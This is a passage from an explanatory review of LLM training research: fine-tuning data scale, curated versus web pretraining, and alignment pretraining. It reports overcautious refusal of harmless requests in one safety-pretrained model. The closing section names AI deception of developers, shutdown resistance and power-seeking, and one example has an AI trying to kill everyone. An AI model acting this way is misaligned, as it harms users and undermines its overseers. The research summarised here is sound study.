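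Those curves also help interpret LIMA's quantity experiment, in which training on more Stack Exchange examples did not improve the grades ChatGPT gave. GSM8K is a narrower source than Stack Exchange, yet accuracy kept rising with more GSM8K examples. This isn't proof, because the models and tasks differ, but it suggests that the plateau in LIMA's grades was due at least as much to the ChatGPT grader as to the lack of variety in the examples.

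### News from after the cutoff

Raghavendra and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can add knowledge. They wrote up 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama 3 8B's training data ends, with a direct question and a two-step question about each. The direct question might be which artist had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the two-step question would then be who that artist's father is (Billy Ray Cyrus). They compared the base model with a copy fine-tuned to reason in steps, using older facts only. They then gave each model the new events either through further fine-tuning or as text in the prompt.

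| Correct answers out of 100 | Before | After fine-tuning on the events | With the event in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, direct | 8 | 65 | 49 |
| Reasoning-trained model, direct | 32 | 81 | 86 |
| Base model, two-step | 12 | 37 | 34 |
| Reasoning-trained model, two-step | 27 | 55 | 71 |

The researchers conclude that training a model to reason helps it absorb new facts and use them. Their results support the claim about using facts better than the claim about absorbing them. Fine-tuning on the events added 25 points to the base model's two-step score and 28 to the reasoning-trained model's, which is no real difference with 100 questions. When the event was in the prompt, the reasoning-trained model gained 44 points and the base model only 22. A model fine-tuned on the LIMA set instead had a two-step score of 48 with the event in the prompt, well short of the reasoning-trained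 model's 71.

The jump from 8 to 65 on direct questions shows that fine-tuning can store facts that pretraining never supplied. But the researchers trained the models on those same questions, so the test measures recall. Both models still made up details about the events. A hundred memorised news items are consistent with Zhou and colleagues' claim that a model learns "almost entirely" in pretraining, but they contradict the stricter version, without the "almost", that Raghavendra and colleagues set out to test.

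### Imitating ChatGPT

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley had found the gap between style and accuracy a year earlier, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), which came out in the same month as the LIMA paper. Many developers were then fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers and reporting that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. The Berkeley group fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models in the same way, using up to 150 million tokens of conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of their best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers write that they were "initially surprised" by the quality.

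The researchers then ran benchmarks. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before fine-tuning on the conversations and 15 after. ChatGPT scored 31. Scores on general knowledge and coding didn't improve either, however many conversations they added.

The imitation model's style, meanwhile, kept getting closer to ChatGPT's. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also used one 13% of the time, and the imitation model did 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. A second answer sampled from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 99% after the first 20 million tokens. In one example, ChatGPT and the imitation model both explained how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, with an introduction, a list of differences and a summary. ChatGPT's answer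 was mostly correct, but everything of substance in the imitation model's answer was wrong.

This result is often cited against small fine-tuning sets, but it is equally a problem for the view that more data is the cure. The set held tens of thousands of varied conversations, and adding more of them did not improve benchmark scores. Data aimed at the task did improve them. About 6,000 synthetic questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27, closing nearly two thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. Some of that gain may again come from format, because the benchmark counts only exact matches, which favours a model trained to answer in a few words over one trained to chat.

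Gudibande and colleagues agree with the hypothesis about where a model's abilities come from. They describe fine-tuning as a lightweight way to get a model to use knowledge it already has, and they found that moving to a larger base model helped far more than adding imitation data. But they dispute that a high rating from crowd workers shows that a model has those abilities.

### Different abilities level off at different sizes

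If models learn style from few examples but need many more to learn maths, no single number of examples can be "enough". Dong, Yuan and colleagues at Alibaba tested this in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data* (2023). They fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on maths, code or general conversation, using from 1/256 of each dataset to all of it.

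General ability appeared with about 1,000 conversations and improved only slowly after that, which the researchers took as support for LIMA. Maths performance kept improving with more data at every model size. Coding performance changed irregularly in the two smaller models, but in the largest it improved by a roughly constant amount each time the data grew by the same factor.

The early plateau in general ability may partly reflect how it was measured. GPT-4 scored the models' responses on MT-Bench, the test of general ability, while programs checked the maths and code. Only the ability judged by a model levelled off. The two kinds of score could also move in opposite directions. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 6.13 on MT-Bench and 14% on maths after training only on conversation, but 2.54 and 51% after training only on maths.

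Dong and colleagues then looked for a way to get both. When they trained the model on maths and code first and on conversation afterwards, its maths score fell to 40%. Mixing 1/256 of the maths and code data into the conversation stage brought the score back up to 46% without lowering the MT-Bench score. The model still needed a large dataset to learn the skill, but a tiny fraction of that data was enough to preserve much of it.

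Later studies extended the curves well past 10,000 examples. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models from scratch, so they knew what data each had learned from. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 50,000 to 400,000 maths examples. Its maths scores rose throughout that range, though by smaller and smaller amounts, while its scores on other kinds of reasoning, such as logic puzzles and questions about code, fluctuated and sometimes fell.

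In the same study, when the researchers trained repeatedly on a fixed set of 100,000 examples, maths scores rose until about the eighth pass. Raghavendra and colleagues made three passes over every set, so their 8-billion-parameter models received roughly 150 updates when trained on 100 examples and 1,400 when trained on 7,500. Some of the improvement they credit to more examples may therefore have come from more training.

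Earlier training stages also mattered a great deal. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model on the same 100,000 examples. The copy that had first been pretrained on an extra 50 billion tokens, mostly maths, scored 21% on a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, while the other scored 6%.

The largest gains from fine-tuning at scale have come in long-form reasoning, where a model works through a problem at length before answering. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1.2 million worked solutions written by a stronger model. Its score on AIME 2025, a maths competition for strong high-school students, rose from 8% to 53%. Scores on many of their benchmarks were still rising at a million examples, though they were levelling off on two of the easier maths tests and had barely changed on one very hard test.

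Size alone doesn't explain this result either. The project's previous dataset had a million examples and produced a score of 39%, so the last 14 points came with only a fifth more data, after the team had improved its questions and changed the model that wrote the solutions. In *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) held size constant by building 36 instruction sets of 20,000 examples each. They found that the range of topics and the richness of individual examples explained over 70% of the variation in the models' loss on held-back data, so the number of examples is a rough guide at best.

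Feuer and colleagues argue more firmly for quantity. Across publicly available fine-tuning sets, they found that size and variety of prompts predicted scores on knowledge, instruction following and safety better than the curation method did, and they present this as contradicting LIMA. The finding did not hold on the benchmark that used a model as judge. This evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment because public datasets differ in many ways besides size, but it fits the pattern that more data looks unnecessary mainly when a judge does the scoring.

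### Lambert's middle position

Lambert accepts much of the hypothesis but rejects the word "superficial". In the 2025 Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he argues that post-training mostly extracts and amplifies useful behaviour already present in the base model. He compares this to Formula 1, where teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, then spend the season improving aerodynamics and other systems. In his account, the best teams improve more during a season than they do from one chassis to the next. His language-model example is OLMoE Instruct, whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between versions while most of its pretraining stayed the same.

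On this view, LIMA got "important intuitions right but for the wrong reasons". A few thousand examples can transform a model's style and raise its scores on chat benchmarks, but those gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. Lambert says this is why Meta wouldn't train its Llama chat models on the LIMA set alone. He says the rough industry norm for excellent instruction tuning is a million prompts.

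Lambert replies to the scaling studies that most of the improvement comes early. He cites OpenMathInstruct 2, a maths dataset whose developers saw gains up to 14 million examples, and notes that the vast majority of those gains came near the start. A power law has this shape. On the maths curve for Llama 3 8B, the first 100 examples account for more of the final score than the next 7,400. Someone who wants a decent result from little data and someone who wants the best possible result can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same curve about how much data to collect. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* takes the case for small datasets further, using programs of a few kilobytes to adapt pretrained models to perform strongly.

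Reinforcement learning is Lambert's main evidence for elicitation. Training on a few thousand maths problems with checkable answers can improve a model well beyond what millions of worked solutions achieved, and he thinks this is only plausible if the base model already had the useful behaviour. But he counts midtraining, which can use 100 billion tokens of chosen data, as part of post-training, so elicitation in this broad sense doesn't imply that a small dataset is enough.

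Lambert also agrees with Raghavendra and colleagues' central point that post-training can teach new skills. But he writes in the Interconnects essay that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and he thinks it is often safer to assume that the model encountered it somewhere in pretraining.

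## The case for replacing web text with curated text

If Lambert is right about where most skills come from, the choice of pretraining text matters at least as much as the choice of fine-tuning examples. Developers rely on web pages mainly because there are so many of them. Advocates of curated pretraining argue that a developer could train an equally good model on far less text by choosing or writing that text for the purpose.

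People have meant different things by "curated". To most developers in 2023 it meant sources picked by hand, such as books, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Researchers at Microsoft went further and had language models write new textbooks. Evidence that web text works better than existing books therefore doesn't show that it works better than textbooks written for training.

### Textbooks written by language models

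*Textbooks Are All You Need* (Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter coding model and the first in Microsoft's phi series. The researchers trained it on 6 billion tokens of web data selected for "textbook quality" and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Training took four days on eight GPUs. The model solved 50.6% of the short Python problems in HumanEval.

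In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) then tried the same approach on common sense and general knowledge. They chose 20,000 topics and had existing language models write about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text on them, with samples of web text in the prompts to keep the output varied. Adding phi-1's data brought the total to about 30 billion tokens, all written by models except for 6 billion tokens of filtered code. The resulting model, phi-1.5, went through this data about five times, for a total of 150 billion training tokens. Training took 1,500 GPU-hours, compared with more than 80,000 for Meta's LLaMA 7B.

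To find out what web text would have contributed, the team trained two more models with the same architecture. They trained phi-1.5-web-only on 95 billion tokens of filtered web text and code, and phi-1.5-web on a mix of roughly 40% web text, 20% code and 40% new synthetic text.

| Test | Web only | phi-1.5 | Web and synthetic | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 | 69.1 |
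| ARC-Challenge, school science questions | 32.9 | 44.4 | 44.9 | 43.4 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 57.1 |
| MMLU, knowledge | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 45.3 |
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | under 3 | 40.2 | 44.6 | 14.6 |
| HumanEval, short programs | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 | 12.8 |

The synthetic textbooks doubled the programming score and raised maths performance from guessing to competence. The two models trained on synthetic data answered the maths problems by writing code. The textbooks added nothing on HellaSwag, which Li, Bubeck and colleagues say arguably depends more on memorised knowledge. Llama 2 7B, which has five times as many parameters and was trained on web-scale data, was clearly ahead on both HellaSwag and MMLU. The textbooks seem to have helped most with problems that resemble textbook exercises and least with broad knowledge.

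Some of that lead may come from format. None of the phi-1.5 models was fine-tuned, yet they could follow simple instructions, which the team tentatively credits to the exercises and answers in the synthetic textbooks. A model trained on billions of tokens of questions followed by answers has in effect already seen instruction data, and it also has an advantage on benchmarks in the same format.

The three models weren't trained equally either. phi-1.5-web trained on 300 billion tokens, twice as many as phi-1.5, so its small lead might have come from longer training rather than the web text. The paper's table of training compute leaves out the web-only model.

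The more basic limitation is that phi-1.5 still depended on web text indirectly, because the models that wrote its textbooks had been trained on enormous amounts of it. The experiment supports the claim that a small model can learn some skills faster from a larger model's writing than from raw web pages, but it doesn't show that anyone could have done without web text altogether.

### Fewer toxic completions

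Microsoft's team also hoped that training without web text would avoid some of the web's toxicity. They wrote 86 prompts meant to draw out toxic text, such as the opening of a sentence about why some group of people is inferior, and graded the completions by hand. phi-1.5 failed on 34 prompts, Falcon-7B on 50 and Llama 2 7B on 54. (The counts for phi-1.5 add up to only 85.) A gap of at least 16 prompts is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the same researchers trained the model, wrote the prompts and graded the answers. The paper also gives no counts on these prompts for the web-only variant, which would have been the proper control. A failure rate of 40% is still far from safe, as Li, Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge.

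In one example, the researchers asked each model to continue a passage in which an AI has just become self-aware after years of taking orders. In Falcon-7B's continuation, the AI tried to kill everyone, while in phi-1.5's it tried to understand the motives behind its orders before the text turned into a lecture on theory of mind. The researchers explain the difference by saying that models trained on the web fall back on science fiction, while phi-1.5 falls back on textbooks. If so, a developer could add documents about how an AI should behave, as well as leaving out bad examples.

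### Cleaner web text beats hand-picked sources

In June 2023, the month phi-1 appeared, a team working on Abu Dhabi's Falcon models reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) argued that web text alone is enough if the developer cleans it properly. They dropped sites on a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, kept only English pages, and stripped out spam, menus and other clutter. They then removed near-duplicate documents and any repeated run of more than 50 tokens. This filtering removed nearly 90% of the original documents and left about 5 trillion tokens, of which the team released 600 billion. They deliberately excluded Wikipedia and other common high-quality sources.

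The team mainly compared its corpus with The Pile, a public corpus of about 340 billion tokens. The Pile is mostly books, papers, code and forum discussions, with only 18% from general web pages. The team trained identical one-billion-parameter models on 27 billion tokens of each corpus and averaged each model's accuracy over six tasks.

| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Web pages, English only | 52.7% |
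| The same, after filtering | 54.3% |
| RefinedWeb, after filtering and deduplication | 56.2% |
| The Pile | 53.4% |
| The Pile, after similar cleaning | 55.2% |

Barely processed web text did worse than The Pile, which draws on hand-picked sources, while the cleaned web text in RefinedWeb did better. But The Pile also improved when Penedo and colleagues cleaned it, which removed almost two thirds of RefinedWeb's lead. The results therefore reflect cleaning, and deduplication in particular, at least as much as the source of the text. The two corpora were also about equally toxic by an automatic measure of rude or disrespectful language.

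Larger models trained on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb matched OpenAI's GPT-3 series on the Falcon developers' tests, but the developers still kept curated sources. According to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), the final mix for their flagship models was 84% web text and 16% curated text, out of 3.5 trillion tokens.

The RefinedWeb and phi-1.5 results are compatible, because Penedo and colleagues never tested model-written textbooks. Microsoft built phi-1.5-web-only largely from RefinedWeb, using a further quality filter to select about 15% of the released extract. That model scored higher on most tests than a Falcon model of the same size trained on RefinedWeb itself. Further selection could evidently improve web text beyond what the Falcon team had attempted with simple rules.

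### A small curated set as a filter

*DataComp-LM* (DCLM) followed up on that possibility at a much larger scale. In this testbed, researchers compete to build the best training set from a common pool of 240 trillion tokens of web text, while the model and training recipe stay fixed. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) ran 416 baseline experiments and found that the choice of filter mattered a great deal.

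Their best filter was a simple text classifier. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. It scored every page in the pool by its resemblance to the good half, and they kept the top 10%. They had to choose what counted as "good", so they compared several options on models with 7 billion parameters. The core score below averages 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

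| Examples of good text | Core score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction data and popular explanations from Reddit | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Mix of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 | 25.0 |

The best-performing set combined OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instruction data, with high-scoring posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a forum where people ask for simple explanations. Web pages that read like good answers to questions were better training material than pages that read like an encyclopedia. The team also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use in picking training text.

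About 200,000 well-chosen documents determined which 3.8 trillion tokens ended up in the final dataset. This small set was very useful, but it didn't replace any web text. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, mostly from this dataset, scored 63.7% on MMLU, compared with 66.2% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

Li, Fang and colleagues also tried the older practice of mixing in Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, scientific papers and code. Replacing a third of the web text with these sources raised the core score for three less carefully filtered web datasets, by 2.2 points for the weakest and 1.4 for RefinedWeb, but lowered it by 1.2 for the DCLM dataset. The team had too little computing power to measure how much such results vary between runs, so the size of that loss is uncertain. Still, the trend across the four datasets suggests that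 hand-picked sources mainly help when the web text is poorly filtered.

Like the instruction data that some developers add in midtraining, the filter gives a base model a head start as an assistant, because the model has read trillions of tokens that resemble helpful explanations. The team found that fine-tuning still brought gains.

### From replacement to mixture

The phi, RefinedWeb and DCLM comparisons are now dated. Nobody tested them on models with more than about 7 billion parameters, and by 2025 researchers were asking how to combine synthetic and web text rather than which one to choose.

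Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. One kind of synthetic text was textbooks in the style of phi. The other was web pages that a model had rephrased, either as clear encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers. For each mixture, the researchers fitted a curve to the loss on held-back text:

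$$\hat{L}(D) = \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

*D* is the number of training tokens, and *B*, β and *E* are constants. The first term shrinks as *D* grows. *E* is the loss that would remain however much more of the same data the model was trained on. Curves fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the losses at 200 billion with an average error of 0.41%.

Textbooks alone did notably worse than web text, and rephrased pages alone did no better than the originals. With large amounts of data, however, a model trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than a model trained only on web text. A mix with one third textbooks also overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two thirds textbooks did not.

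This result doesn't refute phi-1.5, because the two teams measured different things. Li, Bubeck and colleagues gave their models exam-like questions, while Kang and colleagues measured how well theirs predicted 14 kinds of ordinary English text and a set of Wikipedia articles. A model trained only on textbooks will predict other kinds of writing poorly, however well it does on exams. Still, the textbooks did worse than unfiltered web text, which is a weak baseline. Kang and colleagues used a fairly small model to write them, but in other tests they found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't necessarily produce better training data. The result is a good reason to doubt that textbooks alone can supply everything a model gets from the web.

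Rephrasing also works at larger scale. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of synthetic pretraining data for runs of a trillion tokens or more, reports training up to 7.7 times faster than with open web data and average scores up to 5.1 points higher than with Cosmopedia, an open collection of synthetic textbooks and stories. But rephrasing still requires the original web pages, so it doesn't replace web data. The largest open-weight developers haven't cut back on volume either. DeepSeek, for example, used 32 trillion tokens for V4.

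### SYNTH, a corpus grown from Wikipedia

The French company Pleias has kept to the original ambition. In *SYNTH* (2025), it announced a wholly synthetic corpus based on the articles that Wikipedia's volunteers consider most vital. Pleias reports that it generated 79.6 million samples, or about 75 billion tokens, from 58,698 articles. That averages about 1.3 million tokens per article.

Pleias fine-tuned small models for each step instead of prompting one large model. Some samples are questions about an article's content. Others involve combining up to ten sources, editing a passage, solving variations on some 3,000 arithmetic exercises, or writing fiction under odd constraints, such as never using the letter "e". The models that write the solutions are often given the answer and have to write out the reasoning as though they hadn't seen it. Pleias discarded badly reasoned samples and found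 that this improved models even though it left less training data. About 20% of the corpus is in languages other than English. It contains no code, because adding code would have delayed the release.

Pleias then trained two models, Baguettotron (321 million parameters) and Monad (56 million), on fewer than 200 billion tokens from SYNTH. The final runs took under 1,000 GPU-hours, though the whole project, including writing the corpus, took 20,000. In its announcement, Pleias calls Baguettotron the best in its class on tests of knowledge, maths and retrieval, and the model card, *Baguettotron*, puts it close to a Qwen model almost twice its size.

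*It's All Training* (2026), a later paper, makes more modest claims. It presents a larger family of these models and describes them as "matching or trailing" rivals trained on 80 to 700 times as many tokens. The models are remarkably efficient, but they have not overtaken the best small models trained on web text. The paper also reports preliminary fits in which SYNTH gives a lower loss floor (*E* in the formula above) than text from Wikipedia or educational PDFs. Model-written text tends to be easier to predict, so if each run's loss is measured on its own kind of text, the lower floor could reflect that rather than a better model.

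SYNTH comes closest to showing that curated text can replace web data entirely. The corpus already contains instructions, reasoning and conversations, so one stage of training produces an assistant, with no raw web crawl in the training data. But that assistant is tiny and has little knowledge beyond what an encyclopedia covers. Pleias itself writes that fully synthetic training won't yet produce a "gpt-5 at home". The models that generated the corpus were also trained on web data.

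Other developers have used SYNTH to supplement web text. *Nautile-370M* (2026), another small reasoning model, was trained first on about 350 billion tokens of educational web pages to give it broad knowledge, then on about 250 billion tokens of SYNTH to teach it to reason with that knowledge.

### talkie, a model that stops in 1930

Web-trained models wrote all the synthetic corpora, which weakens those corpora as evidence. Old texts don't have this problem. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) announced the April 2026 release of a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, which is out of copyright in the United States. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court cases. The team also trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and amount of computation on FineWeb,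 a large filtered web dataset. The project's model page, talkie-lm, offers the twin for controlled comparisons.

On average, talkie scored lower than its twin. It did about as well on basic language understanding and working with numbers, but fell behind on knowledge. Many of the questions were unfair because they required knowledge of events or inventions after 1930. When Levine and colleagues removed those questions, the gap shrank by roughly half.

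Tests by another group suggest that wording matters as well as subject. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) removed the HellaSwag questions that need modern knowledge and had Claude rewrite a sample of the rest in the prose of the 1800s. They tested two modern models, but not talkie's twin.

| Model | Original | Modern topics removed | Rewritten in old prose |
|---|---|---|---|
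| talkie, 13B | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3, 4B | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5B | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |

Removing modern topics hardly changed Qwen3's lead of about 16 points over talkie. Rewriting the questions cut the lead to less than two points, almost entirely because Qwen3's score fell. talkie's score barely moved, so unfamiliarity with modern English doesn't seem to explain its wrong answers. Much of Qwen3's advantage seems to have depended on questions worded in the kind of English it had trained on. Qwen3 also led on school science, scoring 77.4% to talkie's 55.8% on the easier part of the ARC test, which Luo and colleagues didn't rewrite.

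Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scans and a different range of subjects explain some of the remaining gap with the twin. Text from 1930 was originally on paper, so software had to read every page from an image, and it can make serious mistakes. Their sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* describes clothing of a "l^^ely e^merald ^reen" colour. The team measured the damage by training models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With ordinary scanning software, a model learned only 30% as efficiently as with text that people had transcribed. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. More advanced software reads the pages better, but it sometimes inserts modern facts into text that is supposed to contain none.

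Talkie would have done better with a perfectly transcribed library, so its results understate what curated text can do. But the comparison is also unfair to the web, because giving both models the same computation removes the web's greatest advantage, its size. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could extend their corpus to well over a trillion tokens, while the DCLM pool alone has 240 trillion before filtering. Old books come surprisingly close to the web on everything except knowledge when the amount of text is equal, but a developer training a large model would have far more web text available.

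The cutoff isn't perfect either. Some misdated documents and modern introductions got through the filters, and the model has a little knowledge of the Second World War and the division of Germany. The leakage seems small. When Luo and colleagues asked the conversational version of talkie about 1,025 events from after 1930, it never gave both the right year and correct details for any of them.

### Teaching it conversation from etiquette manuals

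Fine-tuning on a modern instruction set would have taught talkie modern facts and a modern chatbot's manner. Levine and colleagues instead made prompts and responses from old books with a regular structure: etiquette manuals such as *Beadle's Dime Book of Practical Etiquette* (1859), letter-writing guides, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias, and collections of poems and fables. They then fine-tuned the base model on these pairs in a simple chat format.

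This wasn't enough to make it a good assistant. At the start of the next stage, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its instruction-following an average rating of 2.0 out of 5. The manuals contained example answers, but presumably covered few of the tasks people now give chatbots, such as summarising a document. The team wrote synthetic prompts for such tasks and used preference training (DPO), with Claude choosing between talkie's responses. The average rating rose to 3.4, although Claude both chose the preferred responses in training and gave the ratings. The team then did a last round of fine-tuning on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6 to address the remaining problems.

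A model from 1930 needed these modern helpers because no human rater from 1930 is available and the old base model wasn't yet good enough to grade answers. As a result, modern habits crept back in. An earlier, smaller talkie came out of this training "speaking in listicles". In *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026), a developer and writer who looks for models built only from licensed or out-of-copyright text, thinks the base model qualifies but the chat model isn't entirely pure. When Willison asked it for an SVG image (a picture written as code) of a pelican riding a bicycle, it replied that such an image "was generated in 1860" and described the bird's posture. The reply was phrased like a helpful answer but showed no understanding of the request.

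Luo and colleagues tried to keep all modern text out of the responses. They trained their 7-billion-parameter model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They then made a historical counterpart to the LIMA set, with 1,000 examples. Apart from common function words, every word of a response had to come from a source passage printed before the cutoff. Claude wrote the prompts. They also made a larger set of 287,860 pairs under the same rule.

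The small set, extended with 30 dialogues, was enough to produce a rough assistant. In comparisons against GPT-1900, a smaller historical model fine-tuned on modern responses, a model judge chose the small-set version 46.5% of the time and the large-set version 42.0%. On instructions that a program can check, the small-set version was significantly worse than talkie on all four measures, and the large-set version on only one. Again, having more examples helped on the checkable test but not in the judge's comparisons.

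### Coding models from both twins

talkie's web-trained twin also allows a test that the developers didn't run. ricdomolm, in *talkie-1930-coder*, describes a version of talkie fine-tuned to repair software by working through a problem in steps. ricdomolm, in *talkie-web-coder*, describes the same treatment of the twin. The test was a version of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, with 446 problems.

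| Base model | Average solved | Solved in each run |
|---|---|---|
| talkie, text to 1930 | 4.48% ± 0.69 | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 |
| Twin, web text | 5.75% ± 1.04 | 31, 23, 23 |

It is surprising that a model trained on almost no text from the age of computers can fix any of these bugs. Levine and colleagues had found that the base model, given only a few example programs in its prompt, managed only single lines and small edits. The fine-tuning set was large, with 100,000 worked attempts at repairing software.

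The comparison is fair only if both twins learned from the same attempts. According to the description of talkie's version, they did, and the two listed recipes match in learning rate, number of steps and nearly everything else. But the datasets have different names, one for each base model. The most likely reason is that the developer converted and packed the same attempts separately for each. The descriptions don't confirm this, and someone would have to compare the datasets line by line to be sure.

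Even if the data matched exactly, the scores can't show that web pretraining helped. The ± figures are the spread between runs, and the averages differ by fewer than six problems out of 446. The web model solved 23 problems in two of its three runs, as did talkie's version in its two best runs. The web model beat those runs only in its remaining run, when it solved 31.

Both models also score near the bottom of the scale. In *mini-coder*, Olmedo (2025) reports 26.8% on SWE-bench Verified for a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on repair attempts, and 4.0% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size without that tuning. The problem sets aren't identical, but a 13-billion-parameter model that scores 5% is failing nearly every problem. When two models both score that low, their scores can hide a large difference in what they know about programming. The web twin was trained on as little text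 as talkie and was also a weak programmer, so we can learn little from the result about web text at the scale developers use.

### How small is a curated corpus?

LIMA's thousand examples came to about 750,000 tokens. No corpus in this dispute is remotely that size.

| Corpus | Tokens | Multiple of LIMA's set |
|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 7 billion | 9,300 |
| phi-1.5 | 30 billion | 40,000 |
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion | 72,000 |
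| SYNTH | 75 billion | 100,000 |
| talkie | 260 billion | 350,000 |
| DCLM's filtered web text | 3.8 trillion | 5 million |
| RefinedWeb | 5 trillion | 7 million |

A curated corpus can still be very large. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov et al., 2025) assembles about two trillion tokens chosen for being out of copyright or openly licensed. Even phi-1's corpus, the smallest in the table, includes 6 billion tokens from the web. A developer who wants to avoid web text has to find or generate tens of billions of tokens of other text, and so far the models used to generate such text have been trained on web data.

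## The case for putting alignment data into pretraining

Developers mostly curate pretraining text to make a model more capable, but some researchers would also use it to shape how the model behaves. They argue that a base model already has expectations about how an AI acts, because it was trained on so much text about AI, from science fiction to research papers on scheming machines. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) calls these expectations the alignment prior, defined as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviours that a base model draws from when prompted to act as a particular character. Misaligned behaviours include deceiving developers, resisting shutdown and seeking power.

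On this view, fine-tuning comes too late because the model already has a character, and fine-tuning corrects it only in situations that resemble the fine-tuning examples. In other situations, the model may act like the AIs described in its pretraining data.

### Labelling and rewriting harmful text

The idea is slightly older than LIMA. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters, very small even then, on 3.3 billion tokens. In their most successful method, conditional training, an automatic scorer rated each sentence of the training text for qualities such as toxicity, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of the sentence. The model still learned from offensive text, but it learned to associate that text with the bad marker. When the researchers started the model's output with the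 good marker, the average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

Korbak and colleagues also introduced the markers late, to ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training. On a test for leaking personal information, where lower is better, the model trained with markers throughout scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for markers in only the second half and 0.0023 for markers in only the last tenth. The researchers conclude that a model should learn good behaviour from the outset, rather than learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it. But the late models also saw only a half or a tenth as much labelled text, so their worse scores could be due to timing, quantity or both.

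Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, went further and rewrote the harmful text. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and had a Llama model write safer versions, totaling about 100 billion tokens. For example, a page about postcards of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the most harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request, and then into articles on why such requests are wrong. Finally, they inserted a warning marker throughout harmful passages.

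The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different combinations of this text, then gave them all ordinary safety fine-tuning. After that, nearly all attacks failed. Even harmless further training can weaken a model's refusals, so they next fine-tuned the models on grade-school maths and tried the harmful requests again.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
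| Ordinary mix | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education articles | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning markers | about 8% |

Removing harmful text made the model less safe than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns can't learn how to respond to them. If so, a developer can't make a model behave safely just by filtering its training data more strictly.

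The gains may come with a loss of usefulness. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals of harmless requests, but *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* reports that their released model refused 33% of harmless requests in a different set of prompts, about twice the rate of that paper's own models. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) also reports lower general utility than with safety post-training, and calls building safety into every model this way prohibitively expensive.

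### Four versions of one model

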